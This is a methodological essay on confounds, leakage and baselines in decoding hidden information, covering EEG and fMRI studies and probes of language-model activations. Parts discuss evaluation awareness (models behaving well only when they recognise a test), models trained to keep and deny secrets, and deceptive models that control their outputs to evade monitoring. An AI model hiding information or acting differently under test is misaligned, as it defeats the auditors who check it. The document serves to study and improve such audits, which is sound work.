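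In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the released recordings and made new ones with one person. The ranges below cover the classifiers they tried.

| Recordings and test | Accuracy (chance 2.5%) |
|---|---|
| Released recordings, original split | 43% to 97% |
| The same, using a single millisecond from each recording | 43% to 93% |
| The same as the first row, after filtering out slow changes (original classifier only) | 30% to 32% |
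| Released recordings, tested on a person left out of training | 2.7% to 3.4% |
| New recordings, photographs in blocks | 22% to 100% |
| New recordings, photographs in random order | 0.7% to 3.4% |

The millisecond result is suspicious because the brain's response to a picture unfolds over time, yet the decoder worked from an instant picked at random. The failure on a new person is weaker evidence, since people's EEGs differ so much that a valid decoder might fail too. The last row is much harder to explain away. Li and colleagues also gave a made-up label to each block of mixed objects in the randomly ordered recordings. Without filtering, the classifiers recovered these labels almost perfectly. The journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, reports the same broad pattern in six people.

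The original paper had also trained an image-recognition program to reproduce the codes that its classifier extracted from the EEG, and presented this as vision guided by the brain. Li and colleagues replaced those codes with random numbers that were similar for images of the same kind of object, and the program reproduced them at least as closely as it had the EEG codes.

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) conceded in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* that they had used unfiltered data by mistake and that drift had inflated the score. With filtering, their best classifier still reached 48.8%. They also tested classifiers on the blank screens between blocks. If the classifiers were relying on drift, they should have labelled each blank screen as the kind of image shown just before or just after it. They did so 3.8% to 9.1% of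 the time, against 5% by chance.

They then ran their own random-order experiment. With made-up block labels, accuracy was at most 11.4%, compared with an average of 53% for one of Li and colleagues' classifiers on filtered data. When they copied that classifier and analysed each person separately, as Li and colleagues had, they got 19.6%. They attributed the difference to Li and colleagues' sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes with no reported breaks and probably left people inattentive, whereas their own original sessions had lasted about four minutes.

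This is a reasonable case that drift was weaker in the original recordings, but it doesn't show that the classifier detected the brain's response to the pictures. The 48.8% still comes from training and testing within the same blocks, and a state that lasts through a block may change when the screen goes blank. When Palazzo and colleagues ran their own random-order experiment, accuracy with the true labels was 2.1% to 3.0%. They argue that random order suppresses the brain's response to each picture. That is possible, but their claim still hasn't passed a test.

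The chance-level results don't show that an EEG contains no information about objects, since a weak signal might need more data. *NeuroStream*, a later study that also got near-chance accuracy with random order, suggests a compromise in which each kind of object appears in several small blocks. *Decoding Brain Signals from Rapid-Event EEG for Visual Analysis Using Deep Learning* describes a series of papers that used the released recordings and raised the accuracy to 97.13%.

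A decoder's mistakes can reveal a confound. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines recordings of people writing letters, collected one letter at a time. The decoder tended to confuse letters that are neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not only letters with similar shapes. If the researchers recorded the letters in alphabetical order, the decoder was probably detecting when each letter was recorded.

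### Prompts that differ in layout

In language model research, the equivalent of a block is often a dataset. Researchers take each class of examples from a different source, and the sources differ in template, length and topic.

Confounds have become a problem in research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Researchers commonly look for this recognition by training a probe to separate activations on benchmark questions from those on ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions, unlike user requests, tend to have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options.

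In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied layout and context separately. She trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B: one in the usual way, using only the first and third rows of the table, and one using all four rows.

| Prompts | Context | Usual probe says "test" | Probe trained on all four says "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
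| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues, no fixed layout | Test | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was detecting the benchmark layout. User requests rewritten in an academic tone, but without that layout, almost never triggered it, so it was not detecting formality.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the context. The evidence for this is weaker, because she tested the probe on a random fifth of the same four sources. The probe could have learned to recognise each source and the rewriting model's style. The 100% in the second row makes this more likely, since the opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test. A better check would use benchmarks and user requests from sources the probe had never seen.

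Leaks can also lower a score. Some of the rewritten requests accidentally included answers, and before Devbunova removed them, the usual probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites.

Other studies have controlled for some of these differences. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.816 for a probe, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Neither feature alone explains the probe's score, but layout includes more than these two features. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style and length and differ only in wording that suggests testing or ordinary use. This removes the layout problem, but some of the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the probe may detect the mention rather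 than any inference the model makes from it.

### Randomise, then match

The best remedy is to randomise before recording anything, so that the secret isn't linked to anything else that could affect the signal. An EEG researcher can show the pictures in random order. A researcher planting words in language models can write one set of training conversations with a gap for the word, then assign "gold" or "moon" to each model at random. Randomisation works even against confounds that nobody has thought of, although in a small study the groups may still differ by chance.

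When researchers can't randomise, they can match the classes on the confounds they know about. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, while her user requests had a median of 113. She sorted the questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of user requests from each band.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) shows how much matching can change a result. The paper tests whether the activations of a model answering questions about a video reveal if it has seen the evidence it needs. The models' answers rarely indicate that evidence is missing. In one set of clips without the evidence, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the option "there is not enough evidence yet" only 9.7% of the time.

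If all the clips without evidence come from early in the video, a decoder can identify them from elapsed time alone. A baseline that used only elapsed time had an AUC of 0.950. When the researchers also took clips from after the evidence, the baseline's AUC fell to 0.527. On one such balanced set, probes on seven models still scored between 0.733 and 0.905. Using raw image data from layer 0, before the model had processed anything, gave scores between 0.579 and 0.683. Some of the difference was therefore visible in the pictures, so it is fairer to compare the probes with those scores than with 0.5.

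The researchers then ruled out the pictures alone as an explanation. They paired two clips from the same video with two questions, so that each clip answered one question but not the other. Each clip therefore counted once as "enough evidence" and once as "not enough". A decoder that ignored the question would score exactly 0.5, while the probe scored 0.727.

### Keep related examples together

Suppose a researcher records one number from the activations of four models, on two prompts each. The numbers differ between models for reasons unrelated to the secret.

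| Model | Has a secret? | Recorded numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2.0, 2.1 |
| B | No | 5.0, 5.1 |
| C | No | 6.0, 6.1 |
| D | Yes | 9.0, 9.1 |

The decoder gives each test number the label of the closest number in the training data. If the researcher holds out one number at a time, the closest number is always the other one from the same model, and the decoder gets eight out of eight right. If she holds out both numbers from a model together, the decoder labels everything "no" and gets four right, which is chance. A permutation test that moves labels between whole models would also expose the leak, because the decoder would still get eight out of eight with shuffled labels.

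The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps related examples together in either the training set or the test set. The right grouping depends on the claim. To claim that a decoder works on new people, the researcher must hold out all the data from some people. If she will retrain it for each person, she can hold out whole sessions instead. For language models, the groups may be prompt templates, source datasets, the models themselves, or several of these at once.

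Researchers must also split the data into training and test sets before they segment or copy it. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, cites one study that made altered copies of its trials before splitting them and another that cut each period of imagery into segments before splitting. Either way, parts of the same recording could end up in both sets.

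A grouped split can't replace randomising the order of the stimuli. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2022), in *Confounds in the Data*, trained classifiers on one recording run and tested them on another from the same person. When both runs showed the 40 kinds of object in the same order, accuracy on unfiltered data reached 42%, because EEG signals drift in a similar way from the start of each run. One person also had a third run with a different order. For that person, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 33% when the training and test runs had the same order but only 6% to 7% when the orders differed, and no other classifier exceeded 4% with different orders. Ahmed and colleagues describe all the results for different orders as chance, although their own tables mark the 6% to 7% as significantly above it.

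### Choose layers and settings inside the training data

Choosing a layer by its test score is another leak, because the decoder then depends partly on the test data. Nested cross-validation prevents this. A researcher with 20 layers to choose from could divide her models into five groups and proceed as follows.

1. Set one group aside for testing.
2. Among the other four, train a probe for each layer on three groups and score it on the fourth. Repeat until each of the four has served as the fourth group.
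3. Pick the layer with the best average score, retrain on all four groups and test once on the group set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the five groups set aside in turn, and average the five test scores.

This takes 405 training runs, but linear probes need little compute to train. Different rounds may pick different layers, so the final score applies to the whole procedure rather than to any one layer. Anything else learned from data should also be learned only from the training groups. Ben-Ami and colleagues held out whole videos, chose the layer and the probe's settings in inner rounds, and rescaled the activations using only training data.

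Palazzo and colleagues' score of 48.8% was the best from 20 combinations of classifier and frequency range. With about 1,200 test recordings, luck can't explain a score that high. But it depended heavily on the choice of frequency range, since the same classifier scored 31.3% with the full range.

### Subtracting a confound afterwards

Researchers who already have their data sometimes try to remove a confound by regression. For a confound $c$, such as the length of a conversation, they fit a line that predicts each activation $h$ from $c$ and keep what is left over:

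$$h' = h - (a + bc)$$

They should estimate $a$ and $b$ from the training data alone. The adjustment works best when they have measured the confound well, its effect is close to a straight line, and both classes contain a similar range of values. It is also useful when no design can remove the confound. For example, evidence inevitably accumulates as a video model sees more of a video. Ben-Ami and colleagues therefore computed a partial correlation that controlled for how far the video had run, and found that the probe's score still rose with the amount of evidence (partial correlation 0.378).

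Regression can't separate the confound from the secret when the two always occur together. If every test prompt has lettered options and no other prompt does, subtracting the effect of the options also subtracts any signal of recognizing the test. Linear regression can also leave part of the confound in the data. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues argue that no filter can remove the time confound from an EEG, because the mixture of frequencies in the signal itself changes slowly.

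Regression can even create a signal. Suppose conversations are longer when the user is chatty and also when the model has a secret. One activation depends only on whether the user is chatty, so it contains no information about the secret. The four kinds of conversation below are equally common.

| User | Secret? | Length in words | Activation | Predicted from length | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
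| Terse | No | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terse | Yes | 200 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chatty | No | 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chatty | Yes | 300 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The original activation has an AUC of 0.5. After the subtraction, conversations with a secret tend to have lower values, and a decoder that treats low values as a sign of a secret has an AUC of 0.875. This happens because the subtraction mixes conversation length into the activation, and length depends on the secret. Before subtracting a confound, researchers should ask whether the secret could have caused it. If it could, comparing conversations of equal length has the same problem. In the table, the two 200-word conversations differ in both secret and chattiness, so the activation separates them perfectly. It is safer to report how well length alone predicts the secret and to collect new data in which the researcher sets the length.

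## Compare with what inputs and outputs already reveal

A decoder can beat chance on clean data and still give an auditor no new information. Suppose researchers randomly assign each model the secret word "gold" or "moon", and the decoder identifies the word in new models far more often than chance. This shows that the activations vary with the word, but an auditor might also be able to work out the word from the models' hints. The decoder is evidence of privileged information only if it beats the strongest method that uses all the same data except the internal signal.

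Researchers often skip this comparison. Kazei (2026) notes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that studies of probes for correct answers rarely check how much the question alone predicts. Brain researchers argued about the same omission more than a decade ago.

### Predicting a choice from earlier choices

The Max Planck Society, in *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007), announced that researchers had "read" people's intentions from brain activity for the first time. Haynes, Sakai and colleagues described the experiment in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (2007). They scanned eight people who repeatedly and silently chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. The numbers appeared after a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds. Participants then picked one of four answers, which revealed whether they had added or subtracted. During the delay,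 activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, predicted the choice with 71% accuracy, against 50% by chance, the best result among the regions searched. The answers appeared in random positions, so the scans could not have shown preparation for a particular button press.

Haynes and colleagues reported that participants switched task on most trials. People who choose at random switch only about half the time, so the choices were partly predictable from past behavior, even though the researchers described them as random. If someone switches on 65% of trials, guessing the opposite of their last choice is right 65% of the time.

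In *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) repeated this task and a related one, and trained a classifier only on people's earlier responses. It predicted the next choice about as accurately as the published classifiers had from brain scans.

Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), including Haynes, replied to this line of criticism in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*. They acknowledged that in their own studies of free decisions, the previous choice predicted the next one about 62% to 64% of the time, in line with what Lages and Jaworska had found. One of those studies, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011), decoded upcoming decisions with an accuracy of at most 57%, so a participant's last choice was a better predictor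 of the next one than the fMRI signal was.

Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the scans merely contain an echo of the last choice. If the last choice predicts the next one 63% of the time, a decoder that reads the last choice with accuracy $r$ will predict the next one with accuracy

$$0.63r + 0.37(1 - r).$$

Reaching even 57% requires an $r$ of 77%, so the echo would need to be quite clear. Soon and colleagues looked for it in two of their studies by moving every label back one trial, and they could not decode the previous choice from the signals that predicted the next one.

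This is good evidence against a simple echo, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. The reanalysis covered later studies, not the 2007 one with the 71% score, and tested only the immediately preceding choice. Those experiments had about ten choices per scanning run, so a weak echo could have gone undetected. The most direct test, which the reply does not report, would be whether a classifier given the choice history and the scans does better than one given the history alone.

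### Three kinds of secret-keeping model

Cywiński and colleagues built this comparison into their experiment. Besides the models with a secret word, they trained models to follow encoded instructions and models to assume the user's gender. All three kinds used the secret in their replies but denied it or refused to reveal it when asked.

| Secret | Training | Check that the model learned it | Auditor's task |
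|---|---|---|---|
| A word: "gold", "moon" or "cloud" | 300 conversations with hints, none containing the word | Ask for hints about any word it likes | Name the word; one guess |
| An instruction in the prompt, such as "reply in Polish", written in Base64 code | 43,000 examples | Give it new encoded instructions | State the instruction; five guesses |
| The user's gender | 500 questions and answers that assume one gender | Ask two-option questions whose answer depends on gender | Male or female; one guess |

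No method can find a secret that the model never learned, so the researchers checked whether each trained model had learned its secret. They compared it with the original model, both with and without the secret in the original's prompt. Without the secret, the original scored at or near chance. The trained models scored far higher, about as well as the original did with the secret in its prompt.

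The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. For the input-output baseline, it guessed the secret from one prompt and one reply. In other conditions, it also received a reading of the activations, such as the top words from the logit lens or the most active features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers also tried black-box methods, which use only text and change the setting of a conversation to get the model being tested to reveal the secret in its output.

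On ordinary requests, the readings raised the auditor's success rate above the baseline in most settings. The same readings from the original model did not help with the word or the gender, and sometimes misled the auditor. They helped slightly with the encoded instructions, because the original model could already decode some Base64. So for the word and the gender, the gains came from something the training had added.

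The researchers also demanded the secret outright as a baseline. This did poorly because a refusal reveals nothing about the secret. Reading activations worked better than this baseline for all three kinds of model, but black-box methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the encoded instructions and the user's gender.

The first version of the paper reports that activation methods did best on the remaining task, finding the secret word. The later version reports that black-box methods did best on all three tasks. The flaw in the earlier training, which biased activations toward the secret word, probably explains at least part of the activation methods' better result in the first version.

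These experiments are good evidence that activations help a small auditor with one exchange to read, but weaker evidence of privileged information, because a better reader might not need the help. This is clearest for the encoded instructions, since Base64 is a public code with no key and anyone with a free decoding tool can read the secret in the prompt. The researchers picked an auditor that couldn't decode Base64 because the task would otherwise have been trivial. They also acknowledge that a person or a capable model could uncover the secrets through a longer conversation. Each test set contained at least 1,000 exchanges, but the word results come from only three models and the gender results from two.

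### Why a refusal can leave nothing to read

The model has to use the word "gold" in some form to give a hint about it, but it can refuse just by recognizing that someone is asking for a secret. Cywiński and colleagues found the internal trace of the secret in only a fraction of the refusals, which is how they explain why activation methods did worse there. A decoder's failure on a refusal therefore doesn't show that the model has no secret.

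The best tests read the activations while the model must use the secret but its reply reveals little. This is hard to arrange, because the model's output is most likely to give the secret away when the task requires using it, as happens with the hints. The gender models come closer to meeting both conditions than the word models, since advice suited to a woman often looks like ordinary advice.

The Concealed Information Test avoids the problem because a suspect who knows what the murder weapon was can hardly help recognizing it when he hears it named, even if his answers reveal nothing.

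### Building a strong baseline

A word-count classifier is the cheapest baseline and a good first one. It represents each text by how often each word appears, usually with a weighting called TF-IDF that favors rare words:

$$\text{weight}(w) = \text{count}(w) \times \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word $w$. The researcher then trains a linear classifier on these weights, with the same labels and the same training and test groups as the probe. Weights for single words don't capture word order, so it helps to add pairs of words and short strings of letters.

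Sentence embeddings capture more of the meaning. A separate language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the researcher trains a classifier on those numbers. This baseline recognizes paraphrases, but it may lose details that matter, such as who did what to whom.

A capable language model that reads the transcript is usually a much stronger baseline, provided the comparison is fair. If the probe has learned from hundreds of labelled examples, asking the language model for a verdict without showing it any is a poor test. If the decoder is also a language model, the baselines should include the same model reading the text. Otherwise, the decoder may outperform them by reconstructing the text from the internal signal and reasoning about it better.

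The target's own confidence is easy to overlook. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability $p_i$. The entropy of these probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

is low when the model strongly favors one token and high when it is undecided. A transcript doesn't contain these probabilities, so researchers should say whether their baseline had access to them.

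Kazei shows how much the choice of baseline changes the result. He asked small language models 784 factual questions, 488 of them about events after the models' training data ended. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B distinguished these later questions from the rest with 98.2% accuracy, 36 points better than always answering "later", which would have been right 62% of the time. But nearly all the later questions mention a year, and classifiers that saw only the text scored between 94.0% and 95.2%, so the probe's advantage over the best of them was only about three points.

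For each task, Kazei compared the probe with the best of several baselines that used only the question and its category. In predicting whether Qwen would answer correctly, the probe beat the best baseline by only 2.4 points, which was within the noise. On another set of questions, a similar probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 24.9 points. The benefit of using activations evidently depends on the model as well as the question. Kazei also warns that choosing the best probe from 29 layers but the best baseline from only four gives the probe a small advantage even when it has learned nothing.

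Researchers must also give the baseline the same text the target had processed when they took the reading. Another of Kazei's probes predicted whether a model that didn't know an answer would admit it or make something up. It beat the best baseline by 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B and by 7.4 on Qwen. On Qwen, the direction the probe had learned corresponded most closely to spellings of "as", the word that begins almost all of that model's refusals. The probe detected something the question didn't reveal, but an observer could have learned it from the first word of the reply.

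The opposite mistake is to probe the activations after the model has written its conclusion and compare the result with what the question alone reveals. The probe can then pick up the conclusion from the model's text. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, warn against placing probes at the end of a model's written reasoning when the aim is to find out how it reached a decision.

A baseline that uses only inputs and outputs is sometimes more accurate than a probe of the model's activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether activations reveal the routes a model could have taken but didn't, in small worlds described in text. The probe's accuracy on pairs of worlds was 2.0%, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. In a follow-up, Sion found that knowing the choice could reveal the answer by elimination.

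He then designed pairs of worlds that had different right answers but the same model choice and the same activations for the two unchosen options. A decoder that uses only the choice and those activations must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can't be right more than half the time. Accuracy clearly above 50% would require other information. The probe scored 52.1%, which was not significantly above 50% ($p = 0.18$).

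### The test of added value

An auditor who can already read the transcript needs to know whether the activations add to what it provides. The test of added value measures this directly, whereas comparing a probe's score with a baseline's shows only which performs better on its own.

1. Train one classifier on everything except the activations, and a second on the same information plus the activations. Use the same training and test groups for both.
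2. Record both classifiers' scores for every test case.
3. Draw a random sample of the test cases, with replacement, as large as the original set. Calculate both AUCs on this sample and subtract the first from the second.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 10,000. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval for the gain.

Both classifiers face the same cases in every sample, so the luck of drawing easy or hard ones largely cancels out.

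*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) applies this test to a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details in physics problems. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B for the kinetic energy of an object moving in a laboratory and included the irrelevant area of the laboratory floor. The model gave the right answer whatever the area, but its probability for that answer fell by a factor of about 2.8 between the smallest floor and the largest. The researchers wrote four versions of each problem, differing only in the irrelevant detail, and called the model sensitive to a problem if its probability for the right answer fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more. A single answer doesn't reveal this sensitivity, so the same comparison applies even though the model isn't hiding it.

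They tested their predictors on 135 problems, 70 of which the model was sensitive to.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Language model asked for a judgment, without examples | 0.480 |
| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Word-count classifier on the problem | 0.651 |
| Comparison of the model's outputs on two versions | 0.668 |
| Nine measures combined, including entropy and prompt length | 0.705 |
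| Entropy alone, with a classifier trained on the labels | 0.727 |
| Probe on activations at layer 18 | 0.760 |
| The nine measures plus activations | 0.772 |

The probe looks impressive compared with the word-count classifier, but its advantage over entropy is 0.033, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.141. If the true advantage is that small, the researchers would need roughly 1,400 problems for the interval to exclude zero.

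Adding activations to the nine measures raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain of 0.067 runs from −0.001 to 0.137, so it just includes zero. Testing both classifiers on the same problems made the interval narrower. The probe's own AUC is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction. If both classifiers were that uncertain and the researchers had tested them on separate problems, the interval would have extended about 0.12 on each side of the gain, instead of 0.07.

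The interval barely includes zero, so the activations may still add something. A one-sided test at the 5% level would probably have found the gain significant, which is a good reason to choose the test before seeing the data. But the comparison favored the probe in two ways. The researchers reported the best of 28 layers and did not correct the interval for that search. The nine measures together also did worse than entropy alone, presumably because, with so few problems, the extra measures added more noise than information. Measured from the strongest baseline, the gain is only 0.045. Mishra and colleagues describe the probe and the entropy baseline as statistically indistinguishable, and recommend this kind of comparison as the default for future work.

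### A clear win for a probe

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as a booking. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One says how many cables are listed in a report called "Current Stock", then asks how many cables the report lists. The report's title suggests looking up live inventory, but the answer is already in the request.

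The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time about the feature that each request was meant to disguise. Three baselines, based on word counts, sequences of words and letters, and sentence embeddings, were right about 62% of the time. The probes gave 174 correct answers, and no baseline gave more than 137. That gap is nearly four standard errors even without pairing the answers by request, so the probes clearly detected more than vocabulary.

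The internal signal didn't necessarily reveal anything that a good reader couldn't get from the text. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the misleading requests without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only those it labeled as intended. A strong language model given only the text should therefore get nearly all of them right, which would make it more accurate than the internal signal. The result does show that Llama represented the meaning of the requests, which the simple baselines did not capture.

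Choo and colleagues also asked each target model to classify requests in words. On their main test of 920 requests, Llama got all three features right 68% of the time, compared with 94% for the probe. The researchers call this information "structured but silent". However, the probe learned from 1,600 labelled examples, while Llama's prompt contained only four, which may explain some of the gap.

### When the outputs can't be trusted

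A safety auditor could object that these comparisons undervalue internal signals. A deceptive model controls what it writes, so a method that relies on its writing may fail when it is most needed. The black-box methods that uncovered the secrets in Cywiński and colleagues' models worked on models with only one round of training in secrecy, and the researchers leave open whether they would work on models that keep secrets better. On this view, an activation reading that does worse than black-box methods today could still be useful as a backup.

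That is a reasonable argument for developing internal methods, and it suggests a better measurement than overall accuracy. Suppose 100 models have secrets. A transcript reader finds 80 of them, and an activation reader finds 40. If the activation reader's successes are unrelated to the transcript reader's, it will find about 8 of the 20 that the transcript reader missed. If all 40 are among the 80, it will find none of those 20. Researchers should report how often each method succeeds where the other fails. For Llama, Choo and colleagues report that only the probe was fully right on 29.6% of requests, and only the model's own classification was fully right on 3.6%.

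The test must also include models whose outputs mislead, because a probe that works on cooperative models may not work on deceptive ones. The probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie in a prompt. And if a model refuses to answer without internally representing its secret, neither its activations nor the transcript will reveal it.

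## Check that the decoder is not supplying the answer

Every answer from a decoder depends partly on what the decoder has already learned. A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, and a language model that describes activations has learned a great deal before it receives any. Either can produce the right answer from partial information. For example, a probe can learn to infer "gold" from clues that the target never combined. To find out where an answer came from, researchers change the decoder's input or what it has learned, and check whether its answers change accordingly.

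### Teach the probe nonsense

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without relying on the property it is supposed to detect. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to sort each word in a sentence into one of 45 grammatical categories, such as noun or verb.

For comparison they invented a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with such labels. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

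$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network is only a tenth of a point better than the linear probe at grammar but far better at memorising random labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. On another task, finding which word each word depends on, a similar network did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer scores higher. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against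 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

A control task differs from a permutation test because its random labels are consistent between training and test, so a probe can learn them. After an ordinary shuffle, nothing connects the training labels to the test labels, so even a probe that can memorise well scores near chance. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five models for concepts such as intention and obligation while the models judged who was to blame for a mishap. When they shuffled the labels, the probes stayed near chance, which is good evidence that the original results weren't luck but doesn't measure how much the probes could memorise. Their comparison with a word-count classifier is more informative. On the three largest models, the probes beat it at most layers.

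The same idea works for secrets. Suppose a researcher has 40 secret words, half of them metals and half animals, with five models for each word. She trains a probe to classify each model's word as "metal" or "animal". For the control task, she assigns those two labels to the words at random, so all five "gold" models get the same label. If the probe does equally well on this task, it may have memorised a label for each word, and the activations needn't contain the category. She can also test the probe on words she left out of training, because a memorised label for "gold" won't help it classify "silver".

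Researchers have to decide what a probe might be memorising. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Copying works more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on those. The real probes' AUC was on average 0.28 higher than the control probes' on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher on Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes had detected more than position.

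*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as unnaturally simple to learn, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule produces a longer message, so it scores worse than a simpler probe with the same accuracy.

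*Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the probe. It scored 74.5% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on the real labels, which made it the least selective probe tested. The paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is entirely due to the probe, since activations that make words easy to recognise will help with any labels attached to those words.

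Low selectivity is a useful warning, but high selectivity does not rule out a confound, because a linear probe with little capacity to memorise can still detect one. Devbunova's usual probe, which classified prompts with a multiple-choice layout as tests, would probably have passed a selectivity check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore goes too far when it says high selectivity indicates that the model genuinely encodes the property.

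### Compare with an untrained network

An untrained network has the same layers as a trained one but random weights. These weights often preserve enough information about the input for a decoder to work out which words went in. The decoder's score on an untrained network therefore measures how well it can do with information from the input, without anything the network has learned.

*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022) used activations from language networks to predict people's brain responses to the same sentences. It tested 32 network designs at 100 stages of training. Even with random weights, the networks produced predictions that correlated with the fMRI recordings. The average correlation was small but statistically significant (0.019, $p < 10^{-16}$). A significant match between a network and a brain is therefore not evidence that the network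 has learned anything about language. The match did improve as the networks got better at predicting words, which is evidence that training adds something. The result to report is the difference in correlation between the trained and the untrained network.

For a planted secret, this baseline is too easy to beat, because activations from the "gold" model will outperform those from a random network if they merely represent the hints more clearly. Cywiński and colleagues' comparison with the original Gemma is stricter, because that model represents the hints equally well.

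### Give the verbalizer and the target different knowledge

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice's country of origin, tested whether verbalizers answer from their own knowledge. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, each as both target and verbalizer. The target read a short text, and the verbalizer answered a question about the text's subject, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model.

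| Average accuracy on six sets of questions | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the text on average, and the scoring for Patchscopes was lenient. The researchers inserted each activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a success if any answer contained the right word. When they took a single activation from layer 15 and inserted it at one layer, Llama's accuracy on athletes' sports fell from 0.73 to 0.16.

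They then tested whether text inversion could explain the trained verbalizer's success. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer 15 activations, then had an ordinary Llama 3 answer the questions from the reconstructions. This method averaged 0.64 across the six sets of questions, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer at the same layer. Li and colleagues write that reconstruction always scored higher in this matched comparison, but in their own figures the verbalizer scored higher on athletes' sports and positions. With only one token's activation, reconstruction matched the full Patchscopes score on about half the sets. These results show that a verbalizer could do this well by reconstructing the text and answering from it, but not that it does.

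To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained the target on facts that were not in the verbalizer's training data. They invented people, gave each a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport, and trained the target on biographies and interviews of these people. They made three versions of this dataset, called PersonaQA. The table shows how often the trained verbalizer named the right country.

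| Version | Verbalizer | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the people's names | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| The same countries, shuffled between people | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Made-up names and countries | 0 | 0 |

The verbalizer evidently guessed from the name. When Li and colleagues gave it activations from a target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

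Another possible explanation for the zero on made-up countries is that the activations the researchers read, from layers 1 to 15, did not contain the facts in a readable form, even though the target could state them when asked. In a later experiment with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the target's activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38, while blind guessing would score at least 0.10.

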